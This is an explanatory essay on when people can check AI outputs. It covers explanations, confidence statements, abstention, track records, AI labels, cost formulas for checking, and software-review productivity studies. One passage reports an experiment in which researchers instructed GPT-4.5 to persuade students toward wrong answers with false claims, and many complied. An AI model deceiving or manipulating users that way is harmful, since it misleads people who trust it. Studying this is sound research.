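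Comparing a maze with a film review shows why the same amount of explanation can help much more in one task than in another. With the maze, a person can confirm that the drawn route works by tracing it.

A film review begins by praising the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they seem to support the label. To check the label, the reader has to read the rest of the review and weigh the praise against the complaints, which is the task she hoped the AI would do. The highlights save her almost no work, and if she reads only them, she will accept a wrong answer.

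Highlighting can make an answer easy to check. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Drawing a route through a maze is not always enough to let the reader check an answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which exit has the shortest route. The reader couldn't tell from a route to one exit, but could by comparing the shortest routes to all three.

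An explanation can also help by revealing an obvious mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to diagnose the patient from scratch. Programs can be wrong even when their reasons look sensible, as with the film review.

On this view, an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the way the system reached its answer, matters less. A list of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking one prediction, whereas a route through a maze shows that the solution works even if the AI found the exit by some other method. Faithfulness matters more to someone auditing the system to learn how it will behave in future cases.

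The effort of checking an output accounts better for when explanations help than for why they sometimes do harm. If effort were the only factor, an explanation that made checking no easier would leave people relying on the AI as much as before. Yet people given explanations in Bansal and his co-authors' experiment accepted more wrong answers on two of the three tasks, and seeing the apartment formula made people worse at correcting its largest errors. Some people probably take any explanation as evidence that the answer is right, and the extra information probably distracts others.

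### Reasoning displayed by language models

Most of these experiments used models that predicted a number or chose from a short list, and many of the explanations came from separate tools or from the researchers. Language models can now write out a full solution, which should make more of their work checkable. For example, a reader can check each line of a worked arithmetic problem.

Lim and colleagues tested how the layout of such reasoning affects people's ability to check it. They used GPT-5 to answer problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in six formats, including a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They kept 27 problems that the model answered correctly in every format, then planted one error in each of 42 solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors and rated how much they trusted the reasoning.

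Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but plain step-by-step reasoning better helped them detect and locate errors. With the preferred formats, people also more often reported errors in correct reasoning, and some trusted these formats highly but were unwilling to check them. This fits the idea that ease of checking matters more than how much an explanation contains or how well organized it looks. The study was small, though, and its problems averaged fewer than four steps. Its errors were also planted, and these may be easier or harder to find than the ones language models make themselves.

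In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) designed a display specifically for checking a language model's solutions. The model divides its solution into steps that a reader can check separately, each with a goal, assumptions and an intermediate result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest. On mathematical problems, the model performed as well as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and users rated the display as more useful and easier to use.

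In principle, this should make outputs easier to check and repair. But high ratings don't show that people catch more errors. In both Lim and colleagues' study and the beer-review experiment, people favored explanations that did not make them more accurate. Longer or better-written reasons could even lead people to accept more errors. Lim and colleagues cite work by Kim and others (2025) in which explanations increased reliance on incorrect outputs.

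Displayed reasoning will probably help more when the reader can check each step. Suppose a language model gives the analyst a forecast of 140 units and explains that "demand is strengthening and customers are increasingly loyal". She can only judge whether that sounds plausible. If the explanation is instead that one customer doubled its order in March and the forecast assumes it will do so again, she can look up the order and call the customer. She still won't know next quarter's sales, but she can find out within minutes whether that main assumption is wrong.

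## Do confidence statements, track records and AI labels help?

An analyst who receives a forecast without reasons has nothing to trace or look up. She may still have the system's stated confidence in the forecast, a record of how often its earlier forecasts were right, or a label identifying the forecast as AI-made. Only the stated confidence can help her tell the system's good forecasts from its bad ones. The track record can help her decide whether to use the system at all. The label may change how willing she is to accept the forecast, but it usually gives her little reason to think the forecast is right or wrong.

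### What makes stated confidence useful

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, and a user who believes the stated figure will accept too many errors. (Calibration in this sense is a property of the system, while calibrated reliance describes what the user does.)

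Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a system gives half its answers with 80% confidence and half with 60%, and 60% of the answers in each half are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

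A calibrated system can still be no help in finding errors. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasting systems are each right 70% of the time. One attaches 70% confidence to every forecast. The other attaches 95% to half of its forecasts and 45% to the rest. An analyst has time to check 50 forecasts out of 100, and checking always exposes an error. With the first system, she has to choose the 50 at random and can expect to find 15 of the 30 errors. With the second, she can check the 50 low-confidence forecasts and expect to find 27 or 28.

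*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration scores, which come from work on classifiers, miss many of the ways language models fail. During a long task, a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help, and it can be overconfident at any of these points.

### What models know and what users think they know

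Language models often produce better information about their own reliability than their users receive. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but the user normally sees only the written answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of whether the model was right.

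Their 301 American participants each judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and questions | Score for the model's confidence | Score for people's confidence |
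|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about half the time, and people used to better performance would expect too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

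In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with a statement such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. The statements of certainty had a strong effect, so Steyvers and his co-authors simulated a model that always hedged appropriately. They kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In these responses, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

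Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The three models are now old, but with any model, knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only users who can check it or find a better one.

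Small differences in wording can also matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when it began with different phrases:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

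"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, though few speakers would distinguish carefully between them. The percentages rise in steps of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

Hedging can reduce over-reliance, but it can also make people reject correct answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and others (2024) in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people used AI to look up information. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an output reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct responses.

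In Warren and colleagues' experiment, confidence indicators had very little effect. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a medicine. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw sources or a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for a low-confidence one. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

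People may have responded so weakly because each of them saw only one answer. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment saw 40, some hedged and some not, and could compare them. People may also have been unsure what "confidence" meant. When Warren and her co-authors interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

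### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also respond to low confidence by giving no answer, which researchers call abstention. If the second forecasting system in the earlier example withheld its 45%-confidence forecasts, the remaining forecasts would be right 95% of the time, but the analyst would have to produce the withheld half herself.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people become more or less willing to accept an AI's advice when it sometimes abstains. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before they saw the AI's advice and then deciding whether to change it. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. They analyzed data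 from 455 participants, who never learned whether their choices were right.

Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly, acceptance was 38% in the group that always received advice and 53% in the group that sometimes didn't. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73% and 68% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts who always received advice seem to have grown tired of it. On questions they had initially answered wrongly, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment, while acceptance held steady in the group that sometimes didn't receive advice.

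Wolczynski and his co-authors attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own opinion. Self-rated experts in the abstention group did report less of this effort, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point gap must have some other cause.

The experiment is better evidence about whether people accept advice than about whether they rely on it only when they should. The advice was always correct, so accepting more of it could only help participants. If some of it had been wrong, the same willingness might have led them to accept more errors. The system also abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. Abstention should improve decisions most when the system withholds its worst advice and the user can decide well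 without it.

### Learning from results

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people who watched a model make mistakes became less willing to use it. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues found that longer experience with feedback can have the opposite effect. They asked 143 German students to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Students could make their own prediction or use an algorithm's each time, and they earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. The students knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, so a student who always used it could expect to earn €14, compared with €10 from guessing.

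Students chose the algorithm 25% of the time in the first five rounds and 51% in the last five, with nearly all of the increase coming in the first 20 rounds. After every round, they saw the price change, their earnings, and what they would have earned by always using the algorithm. Since they already knew the algorithm's accuracy, they were probably learning mainly that their own intuition was poor. They also had reason to expect the algorithm to err in three rounds out of ten, unlike the participants in 2015 who had greatly overestimated the model. Filiz and his co-authors report no comparison group that played without feedback, so part of the increase may have come from students getting tired of guessing.

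Even with immediate feedback, a few results can mislead. Suppose a student guesses at random and compares her results with an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. After five rounds, the chance that the algorithm will have done no better than she has is about 36%. This falls to about 17% after 15 rounds and 4% after 40. The analyst who forecasts sales once a quarter would need ten years to see 40 results for one product, though she could learn faster by comparing forecasts for many products.

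People with no experience of an algorithm may not adjust their reliance to its quality at all. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao showed participants an algorithm's share price forecast, then let them submit any number. Without a practice stage, average reliance did not differ significantly between a good algorithm and a poor one.

People also need feedback to notice that a chatbot's advice is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American undergraduates answer 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, by false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always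 argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who then switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
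| 2 (128 students) | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, about half of whom had conversations) | One the student was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | The same | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Students in the second experiment were somewhat suspicious, since they rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often.

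Reliance on the assistant started high and fell when feedback exposed its errors. This is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of AI, as is the result of a fourth experiment, in which people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). Conversation also had an effect. In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the assistant switched, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line message giving its answer.

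These figures probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary chatbot would mislead people, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Still, the 67% figure illustrates that a track record can't show whether a particular answer is right. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question, so students who had seen it get four out of four right were more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen.

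### Labels that identify AI work

People often think worse of work when they learn AI was involved. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Explaining that a person had reviewed the AI's output, or that AI had only done the proofreading, did not prevent the loss of trust.

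Hiding AI use is risky too, because trust fell further when someone else exposed it. Schilke and Reimann report in their abstract that disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

AI labels can affect people's behavior as well as their opinions. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) on a large truck-sharing platform that used a voice chatbot to contact drivers. When the chatbot announced at the start of the call that it was an AI, drivers' response rates fell by 11%, and they were also less inclined to accept orders. Adding human-sounding fillers such as "um" to its speech reduced the effect.

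There are good reasons to disclose AI use even if doing so lowers trust. A driver may want to know whether she is talking to a person, and a student whether the professor read her essay. In an experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues (2026), listeners valued AI-made music as much as human music until they learned its origin. They may have cared about who made it as well as how it sounded. A label lets such people act on their values, and paying less for the music is not a mistake if they wanted a human musician.

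But a label is a poor way to help people catch errors. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, 80 of them sound, and readers who can't tell good reports from bad accept 90% of the total. They accept 72 sound reports and 18 faulty ones. If an AI label lowers acceptance to 75% for sound and faulty reports alike, they accept 60 sound reports and 15 faulty ones. The label prevents three errors but makes readers reject 12 more sound reports. It would help readers rely on the more accurate reports only if it led them to check, or if they were choosing between AI and human reports of different average quality.

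Labels don't always make people cautious, either. Irlenbusch cites experiments by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which people followed AI advice that encouraged dishonesty about as often whether or not they knew it came from an AI. In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning. A company could therefore raise or lower reliance on the same algorithm by changing its description, without helping anyone recognize its mistakes.

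### What to show the user

If the analyst's company wants her to rely on good forecasts and catch bad ones, it should give her a confidence figure for each forecast, provided the figures are accurate and vary enough to separate likely successes from likely failures. She also needs to know what the figure means and, when it is low, be able to check the forecast or make a better one. Without that ability, she may be like the participants who recognized doubtful answers but couldn't improve on them.

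A track record is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the system. It should come from similar work, cover enough cases to rule out luck, and show how the analyst or her colleagues did on the same cases. When results arrive years later or not at all, users can't be expected to discover a bad system by using it, so someone has to test it on cases with known answers.

The company could also combine confidence statements with track records by showing how often past forecasts at each confidence level were right. If 46 of the last 50 forecasts marked "90% confident" were right, the analyst would know what the label meant and have a reason to believe it. If only 30 were right, she would know to check the next one despite its label. None of these experiments tested such a display, but it would clarify what confidence means and help the analyst tell more reliable forecasts from less reliable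 ones, which an overall track record can't do.

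## When does checking an automated output cost more time than it saves?

An analyst who knows which drafts to doubt still has to decide whether checking them is worth her time. If a model drafts her sales report in seconds and she spends an hour confirming the figures, she might have been better off writing it herself. How much time she should spend checking depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how long errors take to fix, and what happens if she misses one.

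### The break-even point

Let H be the time the task takes by hand, P the time she spends prompting and waiting, V the time she spends checking, q the chance that the output is wrong, and R the time she needs to repair a wrong one. Assume for now that a check finds every error and never raises a false alarm. She spends P and V every time but R only when the output is wrong, so on average

time with the tool = P + V + qR

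The tool saves time when this total is less than H.

If a wrong output is useless and she has to start again, R equals H. The most time she can afford to spend checking is then

V < (1 − q)H − P

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, and prompting and waiting for an automated draft take 5. If one draft in five is wrong and must be redone by hand, using the tool saves time only if each check takes less than 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 43 minutes. If half are wrong, the limit is 25 minutes. With a 30-minute check, the tool therefore saves an average of 13 minutes per report in the first case and adds 5 in the second.

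Faster generation reduces only P, the time spent prompting and waiting for a draft. Eliminating that time would add only 5 minutes to her checking budget, whereas reducing the error rate from one half to one fifth would add 18 minutes.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of language models on professional tasks, includes estimates based on the same formula. Experts reported that the tasks took them an average of 404 minutes, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The estimates count an attempt as usable only if graders preferred it to an expert's work, and assume that the expert otherwise starts again.

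| Model | Speed of generation alone, relative to an expert | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed after reviewing and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 12.5% | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 29.1% | 1.02× |
| o3 | 161× | 35.2% | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 90× | 39.0% | 1.12× |

GPT-5 would have saved the experts the most time, although it was the slowest model to produce outputs. GPT-4o was the fastest, and it was the only model that would have made their work take longer.

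These models are now old, and it is harsh to assume that experts start again, since a draft slightly worse than an expert's may need only small changes. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that experts using GPT-5 would work 3.56 times as fast if repairs took no time. The real figure would be between 1.12 and 3.56. Even with a perfect model that wrote instantly, the figure could not exceed 3.7 if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft.

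Better drafts help a great deal. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* applies the same reasoning to GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. The article estimates that using the model would save three hours on a seven-hour task whose output takes an hour to check. The formula gives 7 − 1 − 0.28 × 7, or about four hours, before subtracting time for prompting.

### Trying again

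People often respond to a bad draft by prompting again instead of doing the work themselves. Glyph's *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a programmer's blog post, offers a formula for this case:

futzing fraction = (prompting + waiting + checking + price of the tool, converted into time) / (chance of a usable output × time by hand)

If the fraction is above 1, the tool wastes time. The chance of success is in the denominator because a tool that succeeds one time in three needs three attempts on average. In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt takes 5 minutes to prompt, 1 to generate and 5 to check. The fraction is 0.49 if the tool needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it needs four and 1.22 if it needs five.

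Apart from the price of the tool, this is the same break-even point as before, because the fraction is below 1 exactly when P + V is less than (1 − q)H. If a first attempt is worth making, so is a second with the same chance of success. It is often doubtful that the chance is the same, because a tool that has just failed at a task may be unable to do it. At 11 minutes per attempt, the user in Glyph's example should try again only if she thinks the next attempt has at least a 24% chance of working.

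Users may find it hard to judge from memory whether an automated tool saves them time. Glyph compares prompting to playing a slot machine, where people remember the jackpot and forget the coins they put in. Someone delighted that a prompt saved four hours may not notice that she had already spent six hours on failed attempts of ten minutes each. Glyph has no measurements of this, but setting a time limit before starting is an easy precaution.

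### Errors that slip through

In practice, checks miss errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saved 28 more minutes, but someone may lose far more time because of the two wrong figures left in the brief.

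To include this cost, let d be the share of errors that checking catches, and L the cost of a missed error, converted into minutes. Leaving out P, which the analyst spends either way, her expected costs are

accepting unchecked = qL

checking = V + qdR + q(1 − d)L

Checking is therefore better when

V < qd(L − R)

The most time a check is worth is the chance that it catches an error, multiplied by the time saved by repairing that error instead of missing it. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, a repair takes 60 minutes and a missed error wastes 600. A check is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 540, or about 43 minutes. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, it is worth up to about 4 minutes. But if each of those rare errors wastes 6,000 minutes when missed, a check is worth up to about 48 minutes, so checking can be worthwhile even when it almost never finds an error.

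Fahn and Li describe how Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that did not exist. Courts deliberately make such errors more expensive. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation would cost them more than the checking. Some errors are still filed. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed a motion with fabricated citations that the opposing lawyers caught.

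If missed errors are expensive enough, the best choice may be to refuse the tool. This table adds back 5 minutes of prompting and waiting and compares all three options for the 60-minute report, assuming that a check takes 20 minutes and 10% of drafts are wrong:

| Cost of a missed error | Accept unchecked | Check | Write by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | **15** | 31.8 | 60 |
| 600 minutes | 65 | **41.8** | 60 |
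| 3,000 minutes | 305 | 89.8 | **60** |

In the last row, the analyst is right to refuse the tool, because even after a check, 2% of the reports would contain a very expensive error.

The table assumes that her own reports are never wrong, which makes writing by hand look faster than it is. If 1% of them contained a mistake that took up as much time as one of the tool's, writing by hand would take 90 minutes on average in the last row, about the same as using the tool and checking. A fair comparison has to include human errors, which the *GDPval* estimates also leave out.

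A user may also refuse a tool because she doesn't know q. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer with no evidence of where a tool tends to fail has to check everything or take a significant risk.

L is often just as uncertain. Lijo therefore calculates how much time a missed error would have to waste before the tool no longer saves time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each of those errors wastes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. A manager may be able to say whether an error wastes more than ten hours even if she can't estimate the exact figure.

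### More output to check

A tool that saves time on every item can still increase the total time people spend if it produces enough extra items to check. Writing ten reports by hand at 60 minutes each takes 10 hours. If a tool drafts forty reports and each takes 20 minutes to check, the checking takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, a third more than before, even though the human time per report has fallen by two-thirds.

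If the company had stopped at ten drafts, checking them would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking the other thirty takes 10 hours, and whether that time is wasted depends on what the extra reports are worth. Nobody thought they were worth 60 minutes each, but they may be worth more than the 20 minutes each takes to check. If each report gives a small customer a forecast that saves someone half an hour, the thirty reports save 15 hours, 5 more than they take to check. If nobody uses them, the company has wasted 10 hours.

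The extra drafts might also be four versions of each of the original ten reports. Checking all four takes 80 minutes, longer than writing the report by hand, so the extra versions are useful only if the best one is much better than the analyst's own, or if she can discard the weak ones at a glance.

Large volumes are a bigger problem when good outputs are scarce. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and a reviewer accepts all the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. She has then accepted ten good ideas and about twenty bad ones. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) calls this a "contamination trap", in which a constant rate of mistaken acceptances can let in more bad results than good ones as good new results become rarer.

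*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) concludes that better AI agents reduce the human effort needed for each unit of work, but that twice as much work still needs about twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this scaling follows almost directly from the assumption that people must inspect some fixed share of the output. That assumption can fail where software does the checking, as with tests of computer code and formal proofs, or where an agent learns during the task. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time.

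### Could checking fall further behind?

Frey, in Social Europe, calls the time people spend on checking a "verification tax" and expects it to limit the productivity gains from AI wherever mistakes are costly and hard to see. He draws on the theory of Catalini and colleagues, who predict that automated work will outgrow people's ability to check it. In simplified form, their model compares two costs:

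cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay / checker's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. It can be milliseconds for a fault that stops a program from running, or years for an investment in a start-up. The cost to verify includes this delay as well as V, the time spent checking, because the checker remains responsible for the result until the delay ends. Experience lowers the cost to verify, but higher wages can outweigh the saving. A checker with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more.

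A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to verify the result when the cost is within its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for assurance. Together, the two conditions sort all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

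More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left. Catalini and his co-authors therefore expect the runaway risk zone to grow. They also predict that firms will use AI there without verifying its work, which will be "privately rational" because a firm keeps the gains from the extra output while other people bear part of the harm.

Suppose a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes of people's time, but only 100 of those minutes are the firm's. Suppose also that 10% of outputs contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each repair takes 60 minutes. Under the checking rule, the firm should spend at most 3 minutes checking each output if it counts only its own losses, and up to 75 if it counts everyone's. A firm that follows its own interests will therefore skip a 20-minute check that would benefit people overall. Huang and colleagues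 find a similar conflict within firms, where the worker has to do the checking but the employer may lose more from a missed error.

Catalini and his co-authors also expect expert checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over the routine tasks of junior employees, fewer of them will become experts. As early evidence of this "missing junior loop", they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The figure is consistent with their prediction, but it measures employment rather than checking skill, and a loss of skill would take years to appear.

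The gap widens partly because of how Catalini and his co-authors built their model. In the model, more computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not affect the cost to verify, so it can only expand the work that firms automate. If AI also made checking cheaper, the gap could shrink. They warn that a second AI system used to check the first may miss the same errors. They are more hopeful about tools that make a system's behavior easier to inspect, simulated practice for human checkers, and liability rules that give firms a reason to spend more on verification.

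Unverified work is also not necessarily bad. In their model, the harm depends on how much work goes unverified and how far the systems depart from what people want, and there is no harm if the systems do exactly what people want. But without checking, a firm may not find out whether its systems do. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compares the accumulating risk to technical debt, software shortcuts that somebody has to fix later.

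### If the tool improves

A lower error rate makes a tool more worth using, but it can also let more errors through if checking is no longer worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of errors, a repair takes 60 minutes, and a missed error wastes 600. By the checking rule, this check is worthwhile only if more than about 4.6% of drafts are wrong. If a new model reduces the error rate from 5% to 4%, the analyst should stop checking, and the share of her finished reports that contain an error rises from 1% to 4%.

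This is an improvement if the 600 minutes cover everyone's losses, because the time she saves outweighs the extra errors. If they cover only her own losses, her employer or customers may be worse off with the better model. Huang and colleagues similarly find that better AI can make some workers' output less valuable to their employer.

The analyst could also shorten her checks gradually. Lijo models this by assuming that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and is equally likely to turn up in each minute of searching. The first minute then catches roughly a fifth of the errors. If a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error costs 600, catching an error saves 590 minutes, and checking is worthwhile when

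q × 590 / 5 > 1

which means an error rate above about 0.85%. Above that threshold, she should check just long enough that 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. This takes about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts are wrong and less than a minute if 1% are. The better model makes her faster, but her finished work becomes more accurate only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and she stops checking altogether.

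In the same example, trusting the tool too much loses more time than trusting it too little. If 10% of drafts are wrong but she thinks only 1% are, she saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes by checking too much, though refusing to use the tool at all could lose her much more. Lijo has tested over-trust only on an AI reviewer. When told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it let an error through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when told the true rate.

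People can correct such beliefs by checking, a benefit that the formulas leave out. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 0.85%, the analyst would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error, assuming she misses none. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of such a run would be 0.9915³⁵², or about 5%. The first few hundred checks might therefore be worth making even if each takes longer than it saves, because they can show whether later checks are necessary. At ten reports a month, she would need almost three years, but a company that produces hundreds a week could finish within a month.

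Checking can also improve the user's thinking. A reader of One Useful Thing objected to treating repeated delegation as mere inefficiency, because evaluating results always led the reader to rethink the original plan. But the analyst may learn even more by writing the report by hand, so this is not a clear advantage for the tool.

What the analyst learns about the tool's reliability may not stay true, because AI models change continuously. *From Process to Evidence* warns that performance can shift even within a single named version. After an update, she may have to start counting again.

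## Does AI save time in software work once review is counted?

Software teams keep detailed records of their work, so researchers can measure some of the times that the break-even formula has to assume. When a developer finishes a change, she usually submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request, comments or asks for revisions, and approves or rejects it.

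AI can save a developer time while making more work for the colleague who reviews the code. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and half an hour to review. If AI halves the writing time and the developer uses the saved time to write a second change, the two changes together take three hours to write and an hour to review. The total time per change falls from three and a half hours to two, but the reviewer's work doubles. The company gains only if the reviewer has the extra half hour and somebody wants the second change.

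Developers probably finish many tasks faster with recent tools, although researchers haven't managed to measure how much faster, even in the best experiments. Reviewers have clearly had more to read, and the number of releases of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code.

### Time per task

Early field experiments measured output instead of time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, where a random subset received an AI autocomplete tool. Those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. But a developer can also complete more tasks by splitting work into smaller pieces.

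To rule this out, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had developers define their tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included revisions after code review, but not the reviewer's own time.

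Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues labelled developers' activities in screen recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting, which is less than the 19 extra minutes. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Together, these activities took more time than developers saved on coding and searching for information.

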